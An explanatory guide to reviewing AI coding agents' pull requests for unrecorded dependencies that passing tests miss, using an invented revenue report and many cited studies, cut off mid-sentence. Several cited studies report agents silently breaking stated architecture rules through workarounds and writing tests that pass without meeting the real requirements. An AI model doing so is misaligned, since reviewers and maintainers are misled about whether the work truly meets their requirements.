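# Reviewing code changes written by AI agents: how to find dependencies that passing tests do not show

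## What can go unrecorded in an agent's pull request

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it joins the team's shared code. Teams use it to catch mistakes and to make sure a second person understands the new code. Since 2025, a growing share of these changes has come from coding agents, which are AI systems that read a repository (the store of a project's files and their history), edit files, run commands and submit the result for review. Such a change can complete the task and pass every test but still rely on something nobody has written down. The next person to maintain the code then has to discover it, usually when the code breaks.

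Anthropic and Google, which both build AI, report that it writes most of their new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* credits Claude, the company's model, with over 80% of the lines merged into production as of May 2026. In *Cloud Next ‘26*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), says AI writes 75% of the company's new code. Anthropic has since claimed, in a stock-market filing covered by Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, that Claude made over 90% of code contributions in September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic doesn't define "contribution" in the filing and acknowledges there that no third party has verified several of its metrics.

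Counts from outside these two firms measure other things, so they aren't directly comparable. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 129,134 GitHub projects for the traces that agents leave and estimated that between 15.85% and 22.60% had adopted an agent. GitHub more recently counted changes instead of projects, and found that agents started over 40% of them in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*.

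### How a change travels

A developer writes an issue, a short note describing a bug or a wanted feature, and assigns it to the agent. According to *Explore Agentic Development*, part of Microsoft's documentation for its VS Code editor, GitHub's agent Copilot then analyses the task and the structure of the repository, edits files, runs builds and tests, and submits its work. It works in what GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* calls an ephemeral development environment, a temporary machine of its own.

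The agent produces a pull request, a proposed change that people can review before anyone merges it. Reviewers see a diff, which shows the added and removed lines with a little of the surrounding code. Under GitHub's rules, an issue assigned to the agent always leads to a pull request, and the agent requests a review when it finishes.

Automated checks also run on the proposed change, a practice usually called continuous integration. As Kumari explains in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*, a system builds and tests each change before the project accepts it. The tests may exercise a single function or run the new code together with the services around it. If they pass, a person reads the diff and either approves it or asks for changes. If the reviewer asks for changes, the agent edits the code and the checks run again. After approval, the change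 is merged into the main version of the code, which the next developer and the next agent will both build on.

Reviewers never see much of what the agent worked with. The temporary machine disappears, along with its packages and settings. The diff shows the changed lines but often not what they rely on, because that is in a file the agent never touched. Agent-started pull requests are also more likely to change several files. About 87% do, compared with 79% of those with no detected agent, according to GitHub data reported by @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*. This modest gap may partly reflect which tasks people give to agents.

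### What counts as an undocumented dependency

An undocumented dependency is something the new code needs in order to work, but which nobody has recorded where a later maintainer or a tool would look. A revenue report has to get its tax rates from somewhere, so the problem is the missing record rather than the dependency itself. A remark in a chat thread in March doesn't count as a record, because the engineer who upgrades a package in November won't look there. The code may still give correct results on the day of the merge, so an undocumented dependency isn't a bug in the ordinary sense.

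Human programmers create these dependencies too. The case for extra care with agents rests mostly on what they can't see. In GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, Andrea Griffiths describes an agent as a contributor with no knowledge of a team's past incidents or of operational constraints "that don't live in the repository". De La Cruz (2026), in *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering*, argues similarly that AI-generated code does not automatically respect hidden design decisions or implicit constraints. This explanation is plausible, but neither author measured how often such problems occur. De La Cruz's work is a qualitative reading of papers and public talks, and GitHub sells both an agent and an AI reviewer. Agent-written code can also be harder to ask about later. A colleague can often explain odd code six months after writing it,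 but an agent's session is over by then, and unless the team kept a log there may be nobody to ask.

The dependencies come in six kinds, and each has a place where the record should have gone.

The most obvious dependency that can go unrecorded is an outside package, a library that someone else publishes and the project downloads. It belongs in the manifest, the file where a project declares the packages it needs (`pyproject.toml` or `requirements.txt` in Python, `package.json` in JavaScript). Packages have dependencies of their own, so a project that declares ten packages may have fifty installed, and Python will normally let new code import any of them. Many projects also keep a lock file, which pins the exact version of all fifty but doesn't show which ones the project's own code uses directly.

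New code can also rely on another module, a separate part of the same program. The diff shows the line that imports the module, but nothing in the module itself records that the new code depends on it. The people who maintain the module go by its public interface, the set of functions it offers to the rest of the system, and feel free to rewrite everything else. De La Cruz traces this arrangement to David Parnas's 1972 principle of information hiding, under which each module's design decisions are hidden from the other modules so that they can change without disturbing the rest. In Python, a leading underscore marks a function as private, but only by convention, and other modules can still import it. A function that others are to use should therefore be in the public interface. A team can also write architecture rules, which state which parts of the system may use which others.

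Two pieces of code that never call each other can still depend on each other through shared data. Suppose both read a database column named `total`. It might hold euros or cents, with or without tax. An agent that infers this from the name and a few sample rows could easily make a guess that fits today's rows but not those added next year. The unit and meaning have to be written out in the schema, the formal description of the tables and their fields, because a data type such as "integer" specifies neither.

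New code may also rely on behaviour that a component's maintainers never guaranteed. A database query that doesn't specify an order may return rows oldest first for years, until an upgrade or a new index changes that. Engineers call the general pattern Hyrum's law, after Hyrum Wright of Google: with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system, whatever its documentation guarantees. Maintainers sometimes guarantee such behaviour later. In the standard version of Python 3.6, dictionaries kept their entries in insertion order as a side effect of a new memory layout, and the release notes warned programmers not to rely on it. Python 3.7 made the order a guarantee. The right record is a commitment like this from the maintainers in the component's own documentation. If they won't make one, the new code shouldn't rely on the behaviour.

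Dependencies on timing, order and environment are harder to record. The code may work only after another job has finished, or only on a server set to a particular time zone. Such facts belong in configuration files. The job schedule can record which jobs must run first, and the deployment settings can record what a machine must provide. A check or comment beside the code that relies on them also helps. In many organisations, however, the schedule is on a server outside the repository, so an agent working only from the repository cannot see it.

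Lastly, some pieces of code must change together. A web form and the server behind it might each hold a list of the countries the company ships to, with no import or call connecting the two. The best remedy is for both to use one list. If there is a good reason to keep two copies, each should have a comment that names the other, and the reason should go in a decision record, a short dated note of a design decision and its consequences. A line in the context file, the project instructions that an agent reads before it works (often `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`), would at least warn the next agent.

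The evidence about agents is most specific for this last kind. Griffiths warns that agents copy a pattern they find without checking whether a shared function already does the job, and cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found more redundancy per change in agent-written code than in human-written code. A vendor's figure also suggests that agents often fail to reuse existing code. Constantin (2026), in *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code*, reports DesignVerse's claim that "unmanaged" agents used firms' own code less than 60% of the time on legacy systems. The word "unmanaged" suggests a comparison that favours some form of management, so it seems wise not to rely on the exact number.

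### The monthly revenue report

The following invented example has four such dependencies in one pull request. An online shop runs an order service written in Python. Someone files an issue asking for a monthly revenue report, net of tax, that counts only settled orders, meaning those the payment provider has confirmed as paid. The agent submits a pull request of 6 files and 240 lines: the calculation, a table of tax rates, a page to display the report, the entry that registers the page, and two files of tests. All 14 new tests pass because everything the code needs happens to be in place where they run.

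(a) To step from one month to the next, the calculation imports dateutil, a library for working with dates. The shop's manifest doesn't list it. It is on the machine only because the service uses pandas, a data-analysis library that installs dateutil. If somebody removes pandas, perhaps to make the service smaller and faster to start, the revenue report will stop with an error about a missing module, even though the change had nothing to do with revenue. If the service loads all its pages at start-up, the shop may also stop taking orders. Less visibly, even while pandas is installed, nobody on the team has chosen a version of dateutil, and anyone who checks the manifest to find out whether the shop's own code uses it will wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

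(b) The calculation also imports `_net_amount`, a private helper from the billing module that subtracts refunds from an order's total. If the billing developers rename it, the report crashes and someone fixes it within the hour. A change to what the helper calculates would be worse. If they make it subtract card fees too, which is sensible for billing, the report keeps running but shows revenue dropping by a percent or two in a month when sales were steady. After an incident like that, the billing developers can no longer change their own internals without first finding out who else uses them.

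(c) The report selects orders with the status "settled". A nightly job sets that status for the previous day's orders, so the report is complete only if the job has run. Nothing in the new code mentions the job. Months later, an engineer moves the job from two in the morning to noon to reduce the database's load at night. On the first of the next month, the accounts department opens the report at nine, and the last day's orders are missing. In a 31-day month with even sales, that is about 3% of revenue, small enough to pass for a slow month. Anyone who notices will probably start by checking the report's code, which hasn't changed.

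(d) The agent copied the tax rates from the checkout module, so the shop now has two tax tables. When a country raises its rate from 19% to 21%, the team updates checkout and customers pay the right amount, but the report still divides by the old rate. An order for €121 including tax is €100 of revenue, but the report shows €101.68. If true monthly revenue is €500,000, the report overstates it by about €8,400 every month until somebody compares the two tables. Griffiths notes that agents treat duplicated logic as an example to follow, so the next agent to need a tax rate may find the report's table first and copy the outdated rates again.

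## Why tests pass when a dependency is unrecorded

Each of the revenue report's 14 tests runs part of the new code on an input that the agent chose and compares the result with an expected value. One test gives the calculation a single German order of €119, including 19% tax, and passes if the calculated revenue is €100. That comparison does not involve the manifest, the billing module's public interface or the nightly job's schedule.

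A careful team also reruns its older tests. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a benchmark for coding agents, counts a task as resolved only if the tests that failed on the old code now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. The revenue report meets this standard but still has all four of its undocumented dependencies.

### Same outputs, different dependencies

Suppose a test suite runs a program on a fixed set of inputs and compares each output with an expected value. Any program that gives the expected outputs on those inputs passes, whatever it imports or copies to get them. A reviewer therefore can't use the test results to tell apart two programs that produce those outputs in different ways.

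Tests run on the code as it is today, so they can't show a difference that appears only after a later edit. One version of the report might look up tax rates in the checkout module, while another has its own copy of the table. The tables are identical on the day of the merge, so both versions give the same output for every order the shop could receive, and adding more tests of outputs wouldn't reveal a difference. The outputs start to differ only when somebody edits checkout's table. Similarly, a version that calls a public function with the same arithmetic as the private `_net_amount` would give the same revenue until the billing developers changed `_net_amount`.

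*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, describes a real example. The task was to add a helper, `LOG_WARNING()`, to a C++ project and use it for every warning the program prints. The helper writes to standard error, the channel that programs normally use for error messages. Some warnings run over several lines, and the project's maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the helper. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and wrote the rest directly to standard error. Both versions print the same text in the same place. But if somebody later makes `LOG_WARNING()` write to a file, the agent's version will send the first line of each long warning to the file and the rest to the screen.

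The same can happen with business rules. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) points out that two patches can reach the same expected output by different policy paths, and the output doesn't show which path was taken. The revenue report might leave out a cancelled order because it was cancelled, or because its total is zero. Both rules give the same report until the shop starts keeping a cancellation fee, so that cancelled orders no longer total zero.

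A test can inspect source code instead of outputs, for example by failing if the report imports a name with a leading underscore. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and tests tied to implementation details can reject working code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. One of the four main faults was that tests enforced details missing from the task description and so rejected working solutions.

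### What the test machine already has

The report's use of dateutil passes the tests because the team builds its test machine from the same manifest as the agent's temporary machine, and installing pandas also installs dateutil on both.

Benchmarks also miss unrecorded dependencies. For SWE-Bench Pro, engineers prepare each environment with all its dependencies so that the code and tests run straight away. This is reasonable for testing whether an agent can fix a bug, but a high score is little evidence that the agent would declare a package it used.

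The tests might still pass after pandas is removed, because installing test tools also installs the packages they depend on. Tests for a monthly report might well use freezegun, a Python library that fakes the current date during a test and depends on dateutil. If they did, the test machine would still have dateutil without pandas, so all 14 tests would pass even though the live report would crash.

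Databases can differ between machines as well. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Django, a widely used Python web framework. A developer tried to fix duplicate results by adding a call to `distinct()`, which removes repeated rows. The patch passed every test and the project accepted it. Developers later found that it didn't handle duplicates correctly on PostgreSQL, and they reverted it. The issue then stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three approaches and chose a different one.

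The same issue is in SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real issues in open-source Python projects. Yu and colleagues gave it to an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro. The agent also used `distinct()`, and its change also passed every test because the tests didn't cover the database where the mistake matters. A human developer made this mistake first, so it isn't specific to AI.

### Mocks, and tests by the author of the code

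Some components are slow or awkward to run in a test, so programmers replace them with mocks, which are stand-ins that return fixed answers. The test with the German order might look like this:

```python
def test_january_revenue():
    orders = Mock()
    orders.settled_in.return_value = [Order(total=119, country="DE")]
    assert monthly_revenue(orders, "2026-01") == 100
```

Here `orders` is a mock that stands in for the database. When the calculation queries the orders settled in January, the mock returns one order, whether or not the nightly job has run. Whoever wrote the test assumed that the settled orders would be there, and the mock always supplies them. Using a real database might not help. If the test fills it with orders already marked "settled", the test can still pass without the job running.

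Mocks are often the right choice, for example when a test would otherwise charge a real credit card. They still deserve a look in review, perhaps more so when an agent wrote them. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), an analysis of over 1.2 million commits from 2025, found that agents were more likely than other contributors to add mocks to tests. It does not establish how many of those mocks were avoidable.

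The last line of the test also depends on the tax rate, because the expected €100 is correct only at 19%. If Germany raises its rate to 21%, the report's copied table and the test will both still use 19%, so the test will keep passing while the report overstates revenue.

An agent usually writes its code and tests in one session, based on the same understanding of the system. If the code depends on a scheduled job, anyone who thought to test what happens when the job hasn't run would already know about the dependency, and would probably have mentioned it somewhere. Human programmers have the same difficulty when they test their own work. Tests can also enforce incidental choices their author made. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) simulated removing unneeded edits from 6,724 agent patches wherever the agent's own tests still passed. Those tests blocked the removal of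 22.7% of the unneeded edits.

### When the change happens somewhere else

The nightly job's schedule is outside the repository, so moving the job to noon doesn't prompt anyone to run the report's tests, which would pass anyway.

An outage on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for other companies' sites, began with a change of this kind. According to Cloudflare (2025), the company uses a model to score how likely each incoming request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file that lists its features, the traits of a request it uses, and a database query rebuilt this file every five minutes. The query asked for the columns of a table called `http_requests_features` without specifying a database. This had always worked because users could see only the columns in the `default` database.

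As part of an effort to make queries safer and more reliable, engineers changed the permissions at 11:05 UTC so that users could also see the underlying tables in a database named `r0`. The bot query then returned columns from both databases, and the feature file more than doubled in size.

The file went out to every machine on the network. The software that routes traffic there had reserved memory for at most 200 features, well above the roughly 60 that Cloudflare was using. According to the account, the file exceeded that limit, though it doesn't explain how more than doubling 60 features took the total past 200. The software couldn't handle a larger file, so it crashed, and people trying to reach customers' sites got error pages. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were back to normal at 17:06. Cloudflare called it its worst outage since 2019.

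The failure was also hard to diagnose. The permissions change was reaching the database cluster gradually, so the query produced a good or a bad file depending on which part of the cluster it ran on. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers at first suspected an attack.

Cloudflare blames "assumptions made in the past" about which columns the query would return. It gives no indication that AI wrote the query or the routing software. It also doesn't describe the tests for the query, but a test that compared the query's result with the correct list of columns would have passed at eleven that morning. Naming the database in the query would have removed the dependency. Among other remedies, Cloudflare promised to treat configuration files it generates itself as cautiously as it treats input from users.

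### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

No published study seems to have counted how often passing tests hide an unrecorded dependency. The closest evidence is on whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's change that passes the tests, which is a broader question.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. For each patch, the maintainers decided whether they would merge it or ask for changes, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it. METR counted patches that failed the benchmark's automated grader as rejected.

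Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24.2 percentage points below the automated grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

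The maintainers rejected some patches mainly because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards, some because they broke other code, and others because they did not fix the issue despite passing the tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, basic functional errors accounted for "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

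The study has several limits, most of which METR acknowledges. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise after feedback. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The reviewers had no live test runs, although they knew the patches had passed an automated grader. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The changes were small, with the human solutions averaging about 17 lines. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well behind the best.

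METR measured whether maintainers would merge a patch. If a patch imported a private helper, a maintainer might reject it for code quality or miss the import and accept it, and the results can't show which happened.

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's design with newer models. The closest work is Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), in which open-source maintainers wrote the grading criteria and a solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These are weighted scores on deliberately challenging tasks, from a company that sells an agent, so they aren't comparable with METR's acceptance rates. Some of the criteria do cover problems similar to the copied tax table. In one example, the prompt describes a bug in one place, but the bug also exists in a parallel piece of code, and a thorough agent would fix both.

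*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested requirements of this kind more directly, using 303 repair tasks that each included a requirement drawn from real review comments, such as keeping an interface compatible with older code. Each task has separate tests for the bug and the requirement. It also has two reference patches that fix the bug, only one of which meets the requirement, to show that a patch can fix the bug without meeting the requirement. Agents using four models produced 644 patches that passed the bug tests, and 221 of these, about 34%, broke the requirement even though the agents had it in writing. GPT-5.5, the best of the four, broke the requirement in 29.5% of its patches that passed the bug tests, and in 45.4% when the researchers left the requirement out. The second condition is probably closer to everyday work, where much of what a reviewer wants is unwritten.

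He and colleagues could detect all of these failures with an additional test. Their results therefore show how much an ordinary test suite misses, which is a weaker claim than saying no test could have caught the failures.

Yu and colleagues studied design rules that are harder to test, and found almost no relationship across 495 issues between passing the tests and following the project's design rules. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), never exceeded 0.12. Language models judged whether each patch followed the rules, and they agreed with human experts on about 81% of a sample. Random errors in these judgments would weaken the measured association, so the true one may be somewhat stronger. It's also unclear how much these violations accumulate over time. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study by Larsen and Moghaddam of Java projects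 that adopted agents. That study found no change after adoption in the number of architectural smells, which are structural patterns that tend to make code harder to maintain.

### What passing tests do establish

Passing tests show that the code gives the expected outputs for the chosen inputs, on that machine with its installed package versions. If the older tests pass too, the change hasn't broken the behaviour they cover. This rules out many bad changes. METR's maintainers also reviewed a few patches that the grader had failed, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The sample wasn't random, but it suggests that reviewers should usually take a failing test seriously.

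The tests also stay in the repository and run on later changes, which gives some protection even to dependencies that nobody wrote down. For the revenue report, the protection is patchy:

| Later change | Do the report's tests fail? |
|---|---|
| Somebody removes pandas | Yes, unless a test tool also installs dateutil |
| The billing developers rename `_net_amount` | Yes, because the import fails |
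| They make `_net_amount` subtract card fees | Only if a test runs the real helper on an order with a card fee |
| An engineer moves the nightly job to noon | No |
| A country raises its tax rate and the team updates checkout | No |

Even where the answer is yes, the failure appears in someone else's pull request. The billing developers would rename a private function in their own module and find that they had broken a revenue report they may never have heard of.

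## What to write down before the agent starts and when it submits the change

The billing developers could have learned about the revenue report from a short note in the right place before they renamed `_net_amount`. Two good times to write such notes are before the agent starts, when they can still change what it builds, and after it finishes, when a description of the change can show a reviewer what the diff leaves out.

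### Before the work

An agent reads the context file at the start of every session, whatever the task, so the file is the place for facts that matter to many tasks and that the code doesn't show. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, recommend leaving out anything that is already in the README, a project's general introduction. For the online shop, part of `AGENTS.md` might look like this:

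```
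## Rules you can't see in the code
- List every package you import in pyproject.toml, even if the
  machine already has it.
- From another module, import only names without a leading underscore.
  If no public function does what you need, stop and ask for one.
  Some files in exports/ break this rule. It takes precedence over them.
- A nightly job (settle-orders) gives paid orders the status "settled".
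  Its schedule is on the operations server, not in this repository.
- Get tax rates from checkout. Don't copy them. Reasons: decision 14.
```

The rule about underscores includes a permitted alternative because an agent told only what not to do may improvise. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, had agents build a task-management system whose services could communicate only by publishing events. The system had to notify a task's assignee when somebody posted a comment, but the comment service wasn't allowed to query the task service for the assignee. Agents given the design in ordinary prose found various workarounds, and some silently broke the events-only rule.

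The context file's line about the nightly job leaves out the hour it runs, because an engineer could change the hour without opening the repository and the file would then be wrong.

A context file has little room for reasons, and many don't give any. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a census of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories, in which 74% of the directives to agents came without a reason. That makes a rule hard to retire, since a developer who wants to break it two years later can't judge whether it still matters. The reasons can go in a decision record. The usual format, which Michael Nygard introduced, is a short text file that the team keeps in the repository with the code:

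```
# 14. Checkout owns the tax rates
Date: 3 March 2026. Status: accepted.

Context: Several modules need the tax rate for a country. Governments
change rates at short notice, and we would have to find every copy.

Decision: Only checkout has a table of rates. Other modules call
checkout.tax_rate(country, date).

Consequences: Any module that needs a rate now depends on checkout.
The table must keep old rates, because refunds and reports need the
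rate that applied on the day of the order.
```

People who use agents for design work seem to value these records. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports on a focus group with 22 participants at EuroPLoP, a conference on software patterns, in July 2026. Several participants named drafting decision records as one of the most common and least controversial uses of AI. One pointed out that the records also help agents, which otherwise remember nothing between sessions. Another described a document of architectural rules that only people may edit, because it has to be short and precise and applies to both developers and agents.

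This was a 90-minute discussion, and 12 of the 18 people who returned the questionnaire were academics. It shows what some careful people do, but not that the practice works. Still, it sounds sensible to let an agent draft the text but get the reasons from whoever made the decision. If asked afterwards why the report has its own tax table, an agent could probably write a plausible reason that nobody had when the decision was made.

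The task description holds what is particular to one change. A fuller version of the issue for the revenue report might be:

```
Add a page that shows revenue for one month, net of tax and refunds.

- Count only orders with the status "settled".
- Accounts will open the page at 09:00 on the first of the month. If the
  nightly job hasn't finished by then, show a warning, not a total.
- Use the public functions of billing and checkout. If one is missing,
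  tell us what you need and stop.
- Don't change billing, checkout or the nightly job.
- In the pull request, list every new package, every new import from
  another module, and what you assumed about data and timing.
```

The item about nine o'clock is the most useful one here and the hardest to write, because somebody has to find out whether the job leaves any trace that the report could read. Asking about this would probably reveal the dependency before the agent writes any code.

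The evidence for this extra effort comes mostly from experience. *Context Before Code* (2026), an account of building two systems with AI, reports that vague prompts often led to "locally correct but structurally incomplete solutions". The developers had to check by hand whether the code kept each customer's data separate. A participant in the focus group starts with a very detailed plan because an agent given a one-line prompt makes assumptions that the participant doesn't share.

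Extra requirements can make it harder for an agent to produce working code. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites an experiment by Dente and colleagues in which agents passed 27 percentage points fewer tests on average when a task imposed more structural constraints, such as required layers. Failed tests are at least visible, but the result is still a reason to write down only the few constraints whose violation would do harm and leave out matters of taste.

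### Whether context files help

The two best-known measurements of context files seem to contradict each other.

Gloaguen and colleagues collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written a context file. Four agents each attempted every task once with no context file, once with the developers' file, and once with a file the agent had generated. The researchers also ran 300 SWE-bench tasks with and without a generated file. The projects in those tasks had no context files of their own.

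With the developers' files, the agents' success rate rose by 2.4% on average. With generated files, it fell by 2% on the new tasks and by 0.5% on SWE-bench. All three differences are small enough to be due to chance, but agents did significantly better with the developers' files than with the generated ones (p = 0.038). Costs rose by over 20% on average because agents followed the instructions, which led them to explore and test more. Overviews of the repository, which the companies that sell agents recommend, didn't help.

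Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found savings instead in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They had OpenAI's Codex agent recreate 124 merged pull requests from 10 projects, once with the project's `AGENTS.md` and once without. With the file, median run time fell from 99 to 70 seconds, and median output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) fell by about 17%.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Lulla and colleagues chose small changes, of at most 100 lines and five files, and only projects whose context file covered conventions, structure and purpose. An agent reads far more than it writes, and the median total number of tokens hardly changed. They also didn't evaluate whether the code was correct, beyond checking that 50 of the outputs were real attempts at the task. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) points out that they compared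 having the whole file with having none, so their results can't show which instructions saved the time. Together, the two studies suggest that a good file may speed up small jobs, while on larger ones an agent may cost more to run because it does the extra work the file requires.

Neither study measured whether context files prevent undocumented dependencies. Gloaguen and colleagues counted a task as successful if all the tests passed, so their success rate wouldn't have changed even if a context file had led every agent to declare its packages and avoid private functions. Their finding that agents generally followed the instructions is more relevant. It suggests that a team can reasonably use a context file to tell an agent where the tax rates are, but shouldn't expect the file to make the agent better at fixing bugs.

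### When the instructions and the code disagree

A written rule can conflict with the code around it. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* compared the context files of 3,346 open-source projects with their code. The files were good guides to where things are, and only about 2.2% of their 41,090 file and folder paths were real errors. The study also checked 184 rules about which parts of a project may import what. The code already broke 33 of these rules (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken.

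In 26 of the 33 cases, all the imports that broke the rules were older than the project's first context file. One project forbade a standard Go library in its business code, which already imported it in 107 places. The teams seem to have described the architecture they wanted, sometimes in the middle of a migration, without saying that it was a goal. A new colleague would notice that the code contradicts the rule and ask about it, but an agent just receives both.

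Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, tested which of the two an agent follows. They built a small web application and asked agents to add one endpoint, an address where the application answers requests. Each task left open a choice between two options, such as returning an identifier as the number `1` or the text `"1"`, and the hidden tests accepted both. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol.

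With no relevant code to imitate, all four agents preferred the same option for every detail. When the existing endpoints all did the opposite, the agents abandoned that preference in 359 of 360 runs, though this was partly because the prompt told them to follow existing conventions. The agents imitated three example files in 96% of runs when the files handled the same kind of data, but in only 4% when they handled a neighbouring kind. An agent adding a revenue report may therefore copy the conventions of the shop's other reports and ignore a better practice elsewhere in the service.

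The researchers then asked two of the agents for the option that no existing code used:

| Guidance in the task | Runs that passed the tests and used the requested option |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule that takes precedence over existing code | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 60 of 60 |

The rule worked just as well when it was in the context file, in all 60 runs. In four open-source projects, adding a rule to the context file raised the figure from 0 to 117 of 120.

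This is good evidence for adding a sentence like "It takes precedence over them" to the shop's rule about underscores, though it is unclear how much of the effect comes from that sentence, because the written rule in the controlled experiment always included a statement of priority. The agents' choices in that experiment were also small and mechanical. The agents in He and colleagues' SWE-Gate broke written requirements far more often, probably because requirements from real code reviews are harder to satisfy than "return the identifier as text". Agents may also comply less as a session goes on, as they did in work by McMillan cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*. Writing a rule down makes a violation less likely, but someone still has to check for violations, preferably with an automated check where one is possible.

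If the code already breaks a rule, the context file should mark that rule as a goal and list the known exceptions. Otherwise, neither a developer nor an agent can tell an old exception from a new mistake.

### How wording changes the structure

The wording of a prompt can affect how an agent structures the code, even without an explicit rule about architecture. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, Sagenschneider (2026) credits Konrad and colleagues with showing that changing only the wording produces structurally different systems for the same task. They call this "vibe architecting", in which agents make architectural decisions that nobody reviews as such.

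Sagenschneider measured the effect by having Claude Opus 4.8 add sixty business rules, one after another, to a single endpoint of a Java application. One version of the application used Spring, a common framework, where a new rule is usually a few more lines in an existing method. The other used OfficeFloor, where a new rule is a separate function that the agent connects to a pipeline. The agent worked under four kinds of instruction: the bare request, a paragraph asking for well-structured code, an automated quality check that could trigger a rewrite, and the scoring formula. Sagenschneider repeated each combination of framework and instruction ten times.

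To measure how much the four instructions changed each structural measure, he took the gap between the highest and lowest average under those instructions and divided it by the overall average. Measures of total complexity changed by similar, small amounts in the two versions. Eleven measures of where the complexity was, such as how much of it was in a few files, changed 2.7 to 10 times as much in the Spring version as in the OfficeFloor version. In a fifth condition, where an AI reviewer commented on each change, the OfficeFloor version shifted as well.

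Sagenschneider is affiliated with OfficeFloor, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the comparison. But he reports that the more concentrated code did better on comprehension, cost and time, so the experiment doesn't show that OfficeFloor's arrangement is better. It does suggest that in an ordinary framework, two developers who word the same request differently could get noticeably different structures, both of which could pass the tests. A reviewer should therefore be able to read the prompt, or at least the issue, and shouldn't assume that anyone chose the structure on purpose.

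The format of the instructions appears to matter less, at least for strong models. Canedo described one architecture in five formats, from plain prose to typed interface definitions, and gave each to six models. A language model scored the results out of ten. The gap between the best and worst formats was 0.17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.92 for GPT-5, and up to 2.42 for weaker models. The weakest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, built a third of the required endpoints from prose and all of them from the typed definitions. Format probably matters even less for today's best models, which are stronger than these, but the study didn't test them.

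Canedo also gave Sonnet 4.6 the list of required features without describing an architecture. Its average score fell from 8.42 to 5.08. This drop exaggerates the harm, because the judge marked those systems partly on how well they followed a design that the agent had never seen. There were only three runs, but in all of them the endpoints worked and the agent did not build the event system that the design required. A team that wants a particular boundary between two modules has to ask for it, and a plain sentence is usually enough.

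### Before asking anyone else to review

The person who gave an agent its task should be the first to review its change. In *Anti-patterns*, part of a guide to working with coding agents, Willison tells developers not to open a pull request with code they haven't reviewed themselves. Submitting unreviewed code leaves the real work to a colleague, who could have prompted an agent without the developer's help. Willison suggests that developers show they have done this work by including, for example, notes on manual testing, comments on particular choices or a screenshot of the feature.

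For undocumented dependencies, this first review can be short. The author checks that the manifest or a public interface covers each new import. They ask where else each fixed value, such as a tax rate, exists, and what must already have happened for each query's rows to be there. Unlike later readers, the author may still have the session open, so they can ask the agent why it used dateutil and compare its answer with the code.

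The pull request should also have one purpose. GitHub advises reviewers to request a smaller one if they can't state its purpose in one sentence, if the diff touches more than five unrelated files, or if the description is empty or the agent had no plan. GitHub also says that with large pull requests that lack a structured plan, the agent often abandons the work or misses the point of the feedback. The revenue report has six files, but they all serve one page, so it passes. If the billing module needs a new public function, that belongs in its own pull request, so the billing developers can review it without reading about revenue.

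Left to itself, an agent might describe the revenue report as a new page with a monthly calculation and 14 passing tests. All of that is true, and none of it would help a reviewer find the four dependencies. An author who had found them could write this:

```
Monthly revenue report

Purpose: Accounts can see one month's revenue, net of tax and refunds.
Closes issue 482.

New packages
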